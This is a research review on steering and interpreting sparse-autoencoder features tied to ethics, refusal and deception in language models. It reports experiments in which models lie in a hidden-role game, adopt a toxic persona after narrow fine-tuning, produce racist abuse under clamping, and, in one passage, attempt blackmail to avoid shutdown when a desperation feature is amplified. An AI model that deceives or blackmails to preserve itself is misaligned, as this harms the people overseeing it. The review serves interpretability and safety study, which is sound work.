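Anthropic acknowledges weaknesses in the study, which tested 29 features out of millions, estimated each answer from only ten samples, and steered the question as well as the reply. Multiple-choice tests also make refusals hard to observe. The Durmus appendix lists a feature for "Refusal, denial, inability" and one for general safety consciousness, and testing their effects on open-ended replies would have been useful. The study is good evidence that an ethics label can miss part of a feature's effect, but it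 provides little evidence about whether these features make the model refuse.

### Self-reproach, insecure code and a toxic persona

*Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's earlier study of the same model, describes a case closer to the refusals in Mythos Preview. When the researchers clamped a feature related to hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum activation, Claude 3 Sonnet alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself for it, at one point calling itself a deplorable bot. Anthropic found this unnerving and thought it suggested some kind of internal conflict.

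Here the content and the condemnation appeared in the same reply, at the same steering strength. That fits the dual-role explanation, in which one feature promotes both. But the model could also have been responding to its own words. In tests by McKenzie and colleagues, off-topic text was enough to make an unsteered Llama model correct itself, and racist abuse is a much stronger reason for correction. Repeating that test with the first few abusive sentences would help separate the two explanations. A strength of 20 times the maximum is also far above anything the model encounters in ordinary use.

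In the same study, amplifying a feature for unsafe code made Claude 3 Sonnet write a program with a buffer overflow, a classic security bug. Amplifying a very similar feature in Mythos Preview produced refusals instead. Besides being different models, the two had different tasks. Claude 3 Sonnet was completing a piece of code, which gave it little to refuse, while Mythos Preview was deciding whether to break into another process. Neither result should be treated as the normal behaviour of an unsafe-code feature.

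OpenAI researchers found a feature that promotes misconduct much more broadly when amplified. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied why a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or incorrect health advice, can start to behave badly on unrelated subjects. They compared GPT-4o's activity before and after this fine-tuning, listed the SAE features whose activation had risen most, and steered with them to see which ones affected the behaviour.

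The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which fires on text such as quotations from morally dubious characters. Amplifying it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the badly trained models made them behave better. The researchers propose that the model learns many kinds of character from its training text, and that the narrow training strengthens one of the bad ones.

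The feature's label, activating text and effect agree, largely because the researchers selected it for changing misaligned behaviour when they steered with it. A feature that caused refusals instead would never have reached the top of their list. This feature's success therefore doesn't make it more likely that a feature found by searching for the word "toxic" will work.

The effect of amplifying a feature may also depend on the kind of text that activates it. Much of the text that activates the toxic persona feature is in the voice of a bad character, whereas text about fraud or unsafe code usually describes it or warns against it. Amplifying the persona feature could plausibly make the model adopt that voice, while amplifying a fraud or unsafe code feature could make it react to a danger. This conjecture would explain most of the cases so far, though the buffer overflow case doesn't fit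 it very well. Several of the other features that promoted misaligned answers in GPT-4o concerned sarcasm or satire, so someone looking only for ethics labels would have missed them.

### What deception features do

A "deception" label covers at least lying, fraud, pretence and fiction, which share little beyond a difference between appearance and fact. Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 contains an example of this problem. One of the roughly three million features in the model's SAE fired on descriptions of scams, often ones involving an assumed identity, and promoted the words "fake", "false" and "disguise". Judged by either the text it fired on or the words it promoted, it was a feature for fraud or deception.

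It also fired when a user asked the model to play a human character for harmless reasons, such as training call-centre staff. In another example, the feature was already active on an instruction to write empathetic, professional emails, before the instruction to make people believe they were speaking with a real human.

Anthropic considered that the model might have been checking whether the role-play was deceptive, so that it could refuse if it was, or might have classified the role-play as deceptive. It seems at least as likely that the feature represents an assumed identity, whether or not anyone is being misled. The tokens it promotes fit that reading equally well. Anthropic doesn't report amplifying the feature, so it is unknown whether that would make the model lie, play a part, warn about scams or refuse.

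*The Secret Agenda* (2025) tested whether deception labels are useful for stopping lies. It had 38 models play a hidden-role game that a player can win by lying about its role, and models from every family lied. In Llama and Gemma models, SAE features that automated pipelines had labelled as deception rarely activated during the lies. Steering with more than a hundred deception-related features also failed to prevent the lies.

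The researchers conclude that automatic labels can't be relied on to detect or control deception, and describe their results as preliminary. The failure of steering is more informative than the features' inactivity during lies, because an inactive feature can still affect whether the model lies when it is amplified or turned down. But bluffing in a game is an unusual kind of deception, since the rules allow it and very little writing about fraud resembles it. Features that activate on scams might be better at preventing a model from running one. Still, the result shows that turning down every feature with "deception" in its label is not a dependable way to make a model honest.

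The most contentious claim about deception features concerns consciousness. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) prompted a model to attend to its own processing, then asked about its experience. Suppressing features whose labels mention deception and role-play made Llama 3.3 70B claim to have experiences much more often, while amplifying them made such claims rare.

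If the labels are right, the model is most likely to deny having experiences when its deception features are most active. Berg and colleagues don't conclude that the model is conscious, but they think the result counts against the idea that its claims of experience are just role-play, since suppressing role-play features should then have reduced those claims. Suppressing the same features also made the model more accurate on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, which suggests that the features are related to honesty in general.

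This interpretation is disputed, mainly because the feature labels may be wrong. Chat models learn to say that they are AI systems without feelings, and a feature could promote that stock disclaimer regardless of which text activates it. Amplifying the feature would then produce more denials, and suppressing it would remove the disclaimer without making the model's answers more honest. The feature in Opus 4.5 suggests another possibility, that a "deception" feature represents an assumed identity. Changing its strength would then change which character the model presents, and a different character may give a different answer about its inner life.

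The TruthfulQA result is fair evidence against the simplest objection, that suppression just makes the model agree with whatever the prompt suggests. Many TruthfulQA questions invite a false answer, so a more agreeable model should do worse on them. The result is weaker evidence against the idea that suppression changes the model's character, because a model that has moved away from pretence and fiction might also repeat fewer myths.

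A more direct check would ask the model questions about itself that have known answers, such as whether it ate breakfast or has a sister. If suppressing the features makes the model claim that it ate breakfast as well as that it has an inner life, the features are not preventing it from telling the truth about its experience.

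## Telling a changed moral judgement from changed wording

When amplifying a feature makes a model refuse a request, the cause may be that its judgement of the request has changed, or only that the feature makes refusal phrases more likely, and the replies can be identical. For example, either explanation fits the refusals Claude Mythos Preview gives when its unsafe-code feature is amplified. "Judgement" here means only the answer a model gives when asked whether something is harmful or wrong, and the internal state behind that answer.

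### Separate directions for harmfulness and refusal

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) give the best-known evidence that a model's moral judgement and its wording can change independently. They compared the residual stream at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole chat prompt, which comes after the special tokens that close the user's turn. They had noticed that chat models refuse far fewer harmful instructions when those closing tokens are missing, so refusal seemed to form there.

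Ordinary prompts can't separate harmfulness from refusal, because models refuse most harmful instructions and accept most harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues therefore looked at harmful instructions that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the last instruction token, the model's activations for these exceptions were closer to its activations for other instructions of the same harmfulness. At the last token of the prompt, they were closer to those for instructions that got the same response.

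Each direction is a difference between two averages. *HARC* (2026), which follows the same approach, uses 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts for both:

v_harm = mean(x | harmful) − mean(x | harmless), at the last instruction token

v_refuse = mean(x | harmful) − mean(x | harmless), at the last token of the prompt

The two directions are computed from the same prompts with the same subtraction, but at different positions. In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1.

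Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless instructions, so the refusal rate can't distinguish the two. To tell them apart, the researchers described what the user wants and told the model to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. The table gives their two examples.

| The user wants to | Unsteered | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
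| make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The bomb example is more telling. With the refusal direction added, the model answers that a request to make a bomb could not cause harm. If the direction made requests seem harmful, the model should still have answered "Certainly". The researchers conclude that the direction promotes words that express refusal, including "No".

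This also weakens the cake example, because "No" is both the answer for a harmless request and a refusal-like word, so a push towards "No" could hide a small rise in perceived harm. A commenter on the researchers' forum post similarly noted that answering "No" is different from declining to answer. The reply accepted that the direction may work shallowly, by eliciting refusal tokens. Using neutral answers such as A and B, in both orders, would remove this ambiguity.

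A later attempt to reproduce the harmfulness result had mixed success. Steering along a harm direction flipped 33% of Qwen2.5-14B's answers (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*). In Llama-3.1-8B it flipped 23% at first, but none in a second test that matched the size of the push and compared it with a random direction. The harm direction even pushed Llama's answers towards "safe". So the separation is real in some models, but we can't assume that a harm direction works in a new model without testing it there.

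### Steering only the prompt

*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, the forum study behind the fraud example, steered only the prompt tokens, to change how the model perceived the request. The content of the refusals matched the added features. When asked for a strategy for hugging a person, Gemma-2-2b-it declined to generate sexually explicit material if a sexual content feature was added. With a feature for leadership and control, whose top promoted token is "domination", it described hugging without consent as assault. On a question about testing a new bacterium, adding an infectious disease feature produced a refusal that mentioned a "potentially dangerous pathogen".

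The comparison with the refusal direction itself is more useful. When the researchers added that direction to the question about getting paid by a client, the model also refused, but it called asking for payment a legitimate business practice. With the fraud feature, it refused as though the user had asked how to scam people. This is roughly what we would expect if the fraud feature changes what the model takes the request to be and the refusal direction doesn't, but the evidence is only the reasons stated in two replies.

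The example also shows that steering only the prompt doesn't establish whether the judgement or the wording changed. The researchers steered only the prompt, and the refusal direction still worked, because later tokens draw on the altered state of earlier ones. A prompt in chat format also includes the closing tokens where, according to Zhao and colleagues, refusal is encoded. A stricter test would steer the words of the instruction and not the closing tokens.

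### What a phrase-matching score counts

Like Khan and colleagues, He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, measure refusal by searching for stock phrases, here in the replies of Qwen3 chat models. Their score for a reply c is

score(c) = 1 if c contains any phrase in R, and 0 otherwise

R is a list of twelve phrases, including "I'm sorry", "I apologize", "As an AI", "As a language model", "I cannot" and "I'm unable to". A match anywhere in the reply counts.

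A helpful answer such as "I'm sorry your Python process has frozen; here is how to kill it" therefore scores 1, while a refusal on moral grounds such as "That would be stealing, so talk to your employer instead" scores 0. (Both replies are invented.) *COSMIC* (2025) objects more generally that such matching assumes standard refusal templates and fails when a model refuses in some other way.

The way the researchers chose the feature also favours one tied to wording. Like O'Brien and colleagues with Phi-3 Mini, they took the most effective of the features active during a refusal, in this case one beginning "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist". If they measured effectiveness with the same score as O'Brien and colleagues, they were looking for a feature that is active on apologies and produces more of them. Such a feature might well represent something deeper than wording, but this procedure wouldn't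 show it.

The table gives the refusal rates for Qwen3-4B, in per cent, without steering and with the chosen feature's direction added.

| Prompts | Safe, unsteered | Safe, steered | Unsafe, unsteered | Unsafe, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 3.2 | 51.6 | 68.5 | 95.0 |
| WildGuard | 4.4 | 30.7 | 40.5 | 54.9 |
| Alpaca (safe) and a mixed harmful set | 0.8 | 28.5 | 76.0 | 93.0 |

Steering raised refusals by 48 points on safe XSTest prompts, many of which only sound dangerous, and by 28 points on everyday instructions from Alpaca. The model was already closer to refusing the XSTest prompts before steering, so the larger rise there doesn't show that the feature makes the model treat dangerous-sounding words as signs of danger. In log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), the rise is about 3.5 for XSTest and 3.9 for Alpaca. A feature that raised the log-odds of "I'm sorry" by about the same amount on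 every prompt would give similar figures.

The control has a similar problem. Steering with a random feature cut refusals of unsafe XSTest prompts from 68.5% to 2.3%. He, Wang and colleagues attribute this drop to general disruption of the model, which is probably right, but counting phrases can't confirm it.

A second measure can show how much of a change is phrasing. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, used three measures: a phrase-based refusal rate, a language model's rating of how far each reply complies, and counts of particular kinds of vocabulary. They switched off 250 SAE features in Gemma-2-9B-it that are associated with questions about the model itself, such as "What is your system prompt?" The phrase-based refusal rate on such questions fell from 100% to 35%, but the compliance rating hardly changed. The language model classed 40% of replies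 as formal refusals, down from 65%, and 50% as deflections, up from 35%. These figures are rough because there were only 20 prompts, but the phrase-based rate clearly exaggerated the change.

Adding a harmful-minus-harmless direction to questions about the system prompt changed the model's vocabulary, while its refusal rate stayed above 80%. Words and phrases about danger and harm rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, compared with 1.13 to 2.16 for random directions of the same size. The model gave harm as its reason for keeping its instructions private, instead of talking about being a language model as it had before.

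Did it come to regard the question as harmful, or only start talking that way? The experiment doesn't say, because nobody asked the model for a verdict. (The list of harm phrases also includes "I cannot provide", so part of the rise is ordinary refusal wording.)

### Five checks

The most direct check is a forced-choice moral verdict. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) offers a good model. Each scenario has two possible actions, one of which breaks a moral rule, and the measure is the probability that the model gives to the rule-breaking action. To test a feature, a researcher can describe what the user wants to do, ask whether it is wrong or acceptable, and compute

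P(wrong) = exp(ℓ_wrong) / (exp(ℓ_wrong) + exp(ℓ_acceptable))

where ℓ is the logit of each answer. Letters should stand for the answers, with the order swapped on half the trials. The researcher should steer only the description of the request, because steering the answer position as well could promote the word "wrong" directly. A few factual questions in the same format will show whether the feature just favours one letter.

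This check also needs a case where steering is known to change the verdict, since the Llama result shows that steering can fail to do so even along a direction built for harm. Steering with a direction computed from moral and neutral text might provide one. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* has a suitable design: it steers once with a direction for a moral category and once with the summed decoder directions of selected SAE features. If the category direction doesn't change the verdicts, a null result for the SAE features is little evidence that those features don't affect moral judgement.

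The refusal rate on harmless requests shows how far the effect depends on content. A feature that makes requests look fraudulent should mostly affect requests about money, clients or identity, while one that promotes apologies should also affect unrelated questions, such as what the capital of Australia is. Strong steering makes this difference harder to see. When Khindkar and Povarova clamped 250 harm-related features in Gemma, the model refused 8 of 50 ordinary questions, and one reply called learning a language "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor". Steering could have distorted how the model represented learning Spanish, or it could have triggered a stock safety response with the topic inserted.

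A model has little reason to refuse when it is continuing third-person text outside the assistant format. The researcher can therefore remove the chat tokens and give the model a plain passage to continue, such as "Maria asked her client to pay by bank transfer. Most people would say that this was". The researcher amplifies the feature over the first sentence only, then measures how likely continuations such as "wrong" are relative to ones such as "fine". A rise in "wrong" can't come from a habit of opening replies with "I'm sorry". A null result is less informative, because chat training may have taught the model to apply the judgement only when it is acting as an assistant.

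Comparing steering only the prompt with steering only the reply shows where the feature has to act to cause refusals. If steering only the prompt causes them, the feature probably changes how the model processes the request. If only steering the reply causes them, the feature more likely changes the wording, because the model has already processed the request normally. Either inference could be wrong, since a refusal signal can start in the prompt and the model can reconsider the request while it writes.

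The last check splits the change in logits into two groups of words:

Δ_moral = average logit change over "wrong", "unethical", "immoral" and similar words

Δ_refusal = average logit change over "sorry", "cannot", "unable" and similar words

The researcher should measure Δ_refusal and Δ_moral both at the start of the reply and where a verdict is due, and subtract from each the average change over a set of neutral words. A large Δ_refusal with a Δ_moral near zero suggests that the wording changed rather than the judgement. The opposite pattern is only weak evidence of a changed judgement, because a model can use more moral words without judging differently. In the system-prompt experiment, talk of harm increased fourfold, but no one established that the model's view had changed.

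### An invented example

Suppose a researcher amplifies two features labelled "unethical" in the same chat model, each at a strength that keeps the text coherent. The researcher tests the model on borderline requests it usually helps with, such as how to return a dress after wearing it once. All the numbers are invented.

| Measurement | Unsteered | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals of borderline requests | 5% | 80% | 80% |
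| P(wrong), forced choice on the same requests | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| P(wrong), third-person text | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Refusals of plainly harmless requests | 0% | 72% | 9% |
| Refusals, steering the instruction only | 5% | 8% | 71% |
| Refusals, steering the reply only | 5% | 78% | 24% |
| Δ_moral | 0 | +0.1 | +1.9 |
| Δ_refusal | 0 | +3.2 | +1.4 |

The first row alone does not distinguish the features, but the forced choice does. Amplifying feature A raises the log-odds of refusing by 4.33, from −2.94 to 1.39, but raises the log-odds of answering "wrong" by only 0.08, from 0. The other rows are consistent with this, so feature A most likely promotes refusal wording, and "unethical" would be a misleading description of what amplifying it does.

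The move from 0.50 to 0.52 shouldn't count as a small moral effect without further evidence. If the researcher sampled one answer to each of 200 questions in each condition, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.05. The average of 0.50 could mean that the model gives every request a probability near 0.5, or that it gives probabilities near 0 and 1, judging half the requests wrong and half acceptable. In the second case, even a substantial push in the logits would barely change the average. The researcher could tell the two cases apart by checking the results for each request. Feature B also helps, because it shows that this set of questions can register a change.

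Steering feature B appears to change the model's moral judgement. The verdict changes in both formats, steering the instruction alone produces nearly the full effect, and plainly harmless requests are mostly unaffected. Δ_refusal is also positive, as expected if the model refuses because it now considers the request wrong.

Real results will often be harder to interpret. If P(wrong) rose to 0.70 in the forced choice and stayed at 0.50 in third-person text, the feature might affect a judgement the model makes only as an assistant, or it might favour disapproving answers in chat. If refusals appeared under both prompt-only and reply-only steering, the feature could be changing both the judgement and the wording.

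### Where the checks stay ambiguous

Even a clear change of verdict doesn't prove that the verdict caused the refusals, because a feature could change both separately. One way to investigate is to amplify the feature and remove the judgement direction at the same time. For a direction u of length 1, removal means

x′ = x − (x · u) u

If the refusals disappear, they probably depended on the judgement. If they continue while the verdict returns to normal, the feature causes refusals in another way. The reverse experiment removes the refusal direction and tests whether the verdict remains changed.

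This works only if removing one direction leaves the other function intact, which varies by model. Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction from three chat models and tested them on 48 forced-choice moral scenarios. Accuracy in OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5 stayed within the range produced by removing random directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 75% to 60%, while random removals left it near 75%. So in Llama, a feature that acts on refusal may also disturb moral verdicts, and a changed verdict is weaker evidence there than in OLMo. The refusal and judgement directions in Llama had a cosine similarity of only 0.08, so a low similarity is not proof that two functions are independent.

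Removing OLMo's judgement direction raised its refusals of harmful requests from 62% to 74%, and all 12 requests that changed went from compliance to refusal. Reblitz-Richardson leaves open whether moral judgement influences refusal or the direction is merely close to another that does.

Judging something harmful is also different from judging it wrong. Breaking a promise can be wrong but do little harm, and a chemistry question can be dangerous even if the person asking it does nothing wrong. Reblitz-Richardson copied parts of OLMo's internal state between matched requests to find out which information the model uses for moral judgement and which it uses for refusal. Copying 16 directions of moral content transferred 66% of the full effect on moral judgement but only 24% of the effect on refusal, while copying a single harm direction transferred 33% of the effect on refusal. This evidence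 is suggestive at most, because there were only 42 pairs of requests and the confidence interval for a closely related comparison includes zero.

If it holds, an amplified feature could cause refusals by making a request look dangerous, while P(wrong) stays at 0.52. A researcher who asked only about wrongness would conclude that only the wording had changed. Feature A's other results make this unlikely in its case, but for a feature with a less consistent pattern, the researcher should ask about both wrongness and danger for every request.

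## Reconciling the two descriptions and choosing a feature to monitor or steer

After running these tests, a researcher may have a label based on activating text, a list of promoted words and a record of what amplification does. These may differ and still all be correct. The fraud feature in Gemma-2-2b-it fires on accounts of fraud, promotes "scam" and, when amplified, makes the model refuse. An accurate description has to include all three facts and explain how they are related.

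### A description in three parts

In September 2026, *From Input to Output* introduced DAFI (Dual-End Agentic Feature Interpretation), one way to write such a description. A language-model agent states what activates a feature, what the feature promotes when amplified, and how the two are connected. Each statement has its own test, and the agent can revise its work for up to ten rounds.

To test the input statement, a language model writes prompts that should activate the feature and near misses that should not. At least 80% of the prompts must activate the feature, and at least 80% of the near misses must leave it inactive.

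For the output statement, DAFI amplifies the feature in text that already activates it, usually at the token where it is most active. It lists the 30 tokens whose logits rise most and the 30 whose logits fall most, and a judge model marks the tokens that fit the statement. The score, which must reach 0.5, is

(total rise of the promoted tokens that fit − total fall of the suppressed tokens that fit) / total rise of all the promoted tokens

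The subtraction is useful for ethics features because it penalizes descriptions that also fit suppressed tokens. Suppose (with invented numbers) that amplification raises "wrong" by 4, "immoral" by 3, "bad" by 2 and "the" by 1, and lowers "good" by 3 and "right" by 2. The description "words of moral disapproval" scores 9/10 = 0.9. The vaguer "moral words" also fits the two suppressed tokens, so it scores (9 − 5)/10 = 0.4 and fails. Descriptions based on vocabulary projection or token change don't have this penalty.

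A judge model reads the evidence from both sides and rates the proposed link from 1 to 5, where 4 is a pass.

The researchers applied DAFI to 250 features from five layers of Gemma-2-2B. Only 8% of the first drafts passed all three tests, compared with 80% after revision. On 100 of the features, DAFI's output statements scored 66.7% on average and descriptions from token change scored 27.8%. The comparison favors DAFI because it had revised its statements using the same score. DAFI also used about 760,000 tokens of language-model text per feature, while token change used about 5,000, so DAFI is better suited to a short list of candidates than to a whole dictionary.

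For 215 of the features, both the input and output statements passed. The researchers classified how the two were related, with help from a language model:

| Relation | Share | Example of activating text | Example of promoted words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same concept | 29.3% | construction materials | "mortar", "limestone" |
| Different concepts with a link | 63.7% | tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai" |
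| No established link | 7.0% | "progress" | "whilst", "enquiry" |

One feature with linked concepts fires on "alone" and promotes "horrible", "disgusting", "cruel" and "terrible". Neuronpedia labels it "isolation and individualism", which doesn't reflect the words it promotes. Someone who saw only those words might call it a cruelty feature, but a cruelty monitor built on it would flag people who mention that they live alone.

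DAFI's explanation is that cues of isolation evoke strongly negative feelings. That's plausible, but the test checks only whether the link makes sense given the evidence, and a language model can find a sensible link between most pairs of topics. The agent also gets a low score if it finds no link, so 7.0% may be an underestimate. The other shares are approximate too, since two of the paper's authors independently classified 40 features and agreed on the relation for 70% of them.

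These shares are for ordinary features in a model without chat training. They could be quite different for ethics features in a chat model, where training has linked descriptions of harm to refusals.

The paper also shows why an input statement should mention context. One feature stayed inactive on all 255,994 tokens when the researchers tested each token alone. When they put "Despite" in front, it fired on 39 of them, including "soundness" and "flawless". A list of activating words would be misleading here, because those words don't activate the feature by themselves.

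### What a feature feeds into

Two features can have similar labels and promote similar words but behave differently, because they act through different features in later layers. *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026), a preliminary note from Anthropic, describes two features that both fire on "green" and promote words related to green. Suppressing one changed a model's answer about the colour of grass from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other did nothing.

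The feature that had no effect feeds later features for hex colour codes, which represent colours in web pages. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green instead, suppressing this feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

To find these connections, they use a measure called TWERA. It starts from the virtual weight between two features, which in the simplest case is

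v_ij = e_j · d_i

Here d_i is the earlier feature's decoder direction and e_j is the later feature's encoder direction, so v_ij measures how strongly the first feature directly activates the second. TWERA weights this number by how strongly the two features are active together in ordinary text. Suppose an "unethical" feature has a virtual weight of 0.5 to a refusal feature and 0.7 to a crime fiction feature. If it often fires with the refusal feature and almost never with the crime fiction feature, TWERA ranks the refusal feature first.

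Goel and colleagues tested whether this information helps to predict the effects of steering. They collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, where suppressing only one feature in each group changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group from most to least likely to be that one. The error for a group of n features is

(rank given to the right feature − 1) / (n − 1)

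A perfect ranking scores 0 and guessing averages 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average error |
|---|---|
| Activating examples | 0.457 |
| Activating examples and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Activating examples and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

In a group of four, an error of 0.457 puts the right feature at position 2.4 on average, and an error of 0.355 puts it at 2.1, compared with 2.5 for guessing. The improvement is modest, and ten groups is a very small sample. The researchers also chose features that looked alike by the usual descriptions, so those descriptions were bound to do badly.

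In their other example, which is closer to ethics, they amplified several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. The test was a scenario where the model learns that it will be shut down and has material it could use to blackmail the person responsible. Normally the model recognises the test and refuses to take part. Two of the features activated on similar text and promoted similar words, but one fed features for describing a willingness to act, while the other fed features for acting on it. Amplifying the second made the model attempt blackmail, and none of the other features had this effect.

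Labels based on activating text usually miss this difference between reading about something and doing it. The note gives no success rate for the blackmail result, so the evidence is encouraging but anecdotal. A similar analysis could be useful for the fraud feature in Gemma, since public SAEs cover all of that model's layers. If the feature feeds refusal features in later layers, the list of its downstream features might reveal the refusals that its label and top promoted word both miss. However, a virtual weight covers only the direct path between two features, so it could miss an effect that passes through attention.

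### Writing the account

For the fraud feature, a single account might read:

Feature 16365 in layer 5 of Gemma-2-2b-it fires on text about fraud and most directly promotes "scam". Adding it to the tokens of an innocent business question, at about its highest natural activation, makes the model refuse as though the user had asked how to run a scam. The feature probably makes the request look fraudulent. This was tested on few prompts.

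Only the part after "probably" is explanation, so a reader who disagrees with it can still use the observations before it. If there is only room for a short name, "fraud; causes refusals when amplified" is safer than "fraud" or "refusal" alone.

An account of a feature's effect should include the steering strength, because the effect can change with it, as it did for the disclaimer features in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*. Claims that suppressing a feature does nothing also need care. In the same study, suppressing three features together left placeholder codes in some replies, but suppressing them one at a time did not, apparently because the features could substitute for one another. An ethics feature with several near-duplicates might likewise look unimportant when suppressed alone.

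If two claims about a feature still seem to conflict, it is usually best to narrow them. For example, "promotes moral language" and "does not change moral verdicts" are compatible once each is limited to the prompts and amplification strengths at which it was observed.

### Scoring features for steering

A researcher who wants to steer a model has to choose among thousands of features and can't describe each one fully. Arad and colleagues propose two scores that need little enough computation to use on many features. Both start from the 20 tokens that a feature's vocabulary projection ranks highest.

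For the input score, they take between 20 and 100 sentences that strongly activate the feature and find the most active token in each. If T is the set of these tokens and L is the list of 20 projected tokens, then

S_in = (number of tokens in T that are also in L) / (number of tokens in T)

For the output score, they give the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and amplify the feature strongly. They find the listed token that now ranks highest among the model's predictions and compute

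P = (1 − r/|V|) p

where r is that token's rank, p is its probability and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The output score, S_out, is P with amplification minus P without it.

The rank has almost no effect on S_out. Gemma 2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so even a token ranked 1,000th loses only 0.4% of its score. In practice, S_out is roughly the probability that amplification gives to the most likely token on the list.

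The name "input score" is also a little misleading, because the score measures whether a feature fires on the words it promotes, not how well it detects a concept. For example, a feature that detects fraud perfectly but promotes apologies would have an input score of zero.

In Gemma 2, input scores are high in the first half of the model and output scores are high in the last third. Both tend to be low in between. Very few features score high on both, and those that do can steer oddly, promoting words that tend to follow their listed words. For example, amplifying a "contact" feature produced repeated mentions of "lenses".

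Features with high output scores produced more of their listed words in longer texts. Keeping only features with a score of at least 0.9 raised the average from 0.5–0.6 listed words per text to 1.1–1.4. This comparison is partly circular, because both the score and the measure of success depend on the same word list.

### Detection and steering on AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) provides a more independent test, a benchmark that measures detection and steering separately. It uses two layers from each of the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 500 concepts per layer drawn from Neuronpedia's feature labels.

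For detection, each method scores passages that do or don't contain the concept. Some of the passages without the concept use a related word in a different sense. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a random passage with the concept scores higher than a random passage without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

For steering, a judge model rates each reply from 0 to 2 on whether it includes the concept (C), follows the instruction (I) and is fluent (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

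score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

If a reply gets a zero on any of the three scores, its overall score is zero, so a feature that makes the model repeat one word can't score well. The table gives averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature with the concept as its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
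| SAE feature that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The last two rows matter most here because they show that better detection doesn't guarantee better steering. Wu and colleagues used 144 labelled passages per concept to find the SAE feature that detected it best. This raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score. The linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity, is an even clearer example, with one of the best detection scores and one of the worst steering scores.

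The detection results also show that the feature with the right label is often not the best detector. But they may make detection look too easy. A classifier that only counts words scored 0.914, almost the same as the best SAE features, so much of the task can be solved from vocabulary. It would be harder to tell a confession of fraud from a warning about it.

Arad and colleagues used the same benchmark to test their output score. At layer 20 of the 9B model, steering scored 0.293 with all the features and 0.546 with only those whose output score was at least 0.1. At layer 31, the same filter raised the score from 0.387 to 0.470. Prompting scored 1.075 in the layer 20 comparison and 1.072 in the layer 31 comparison.

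The nearly threefold improvement they report compares their 0.546 with the 0.191 that Wu and colleagues reported for SAEs. Compared with their own unfiltered result, the improvement is 1.9-fold. The filter also drops concepts whose features score badly, while the figures for prompting cover all the concepts. For a particular ethics concept, the filter may remove every candidate feature.

Later results are mixed. *From Input to Output* tested the same filter on the 2B model and compared average steering scores while varying the share of features each filter kept. A judge that read the DAFI descriptions chose features that steered 30.5% better than those chosen by output score, and 23.2% better than no filter. This implies that the output score did about 6% worse than no filter. The two studies used different model sizes, judges, instructions and rules for choosing strengths, so it's unclear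 why the filter stopped working.

### Why a high output score does not confirm a moral label

The output score doesn't depend on the feature's label. Suppose a feature labelled "unethical" has "sorry", "cannot" and "unfortunately" at the top of its projection. Without steering, "sorry" has almost no chance of following "In my experience,". If amplification raises its probability to 0.6, the output score is about 0.6, well above the threshold of 0.1. The score correctly shows that the feature promotes the words in its projection, but not that it makes the model behave unethically or changes the model's view of what is unethical.

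AxBench might not catch the problem either. Its judge checks whether the concept appears in the reply, and "I can't help with that because it would be unethical" mentions the concept. The reply would lose points for not following the instruction, but so would many steered replies that have nothing to do with refusal.

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and discard an effective feature. Amplifying the fraud feature strongly affected a chat model's behaviour, but the filter would probably have discarded it because it comes from layer 5, where output scores are usually close to zero.

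A low output score is therefore not very informative about an ethics feature whose effect comes from later layers. When the score is high, the researcher should read the projected words before trusting the label.

### Does a clearer feature steer better?

Features with clear descriptions may not be the best for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues tested this in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (2026) by training 90 SAEs on three models. For each SAE, they measured how well a language model could use descriptions of the SAE's features to predict which text activates them, and how well the features steered on AxBench.

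The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between how clear an SAE's features were and how well it steered was 0.298, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no association. In a pair of SAEs, the one with clearer features was also better for steering about 65% of the time. The comparison is between whole SAEs, so it doesn't directly show whether the clearer of two features in the same SAE steers better.

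Wang and colleagues also propose a different way to choose features, based on how much amplification changes the model's confidence in its next token. In the version they use, the change is

ΔC = −ln(p_after) + ln(p_before)

where p is the probability of the most likely token. If amplification raises it from 0.2 to 0.9, ΔC is about −1.5. They select features with large changes in either direction. Among these, the correlation between clarity and steering fell to 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

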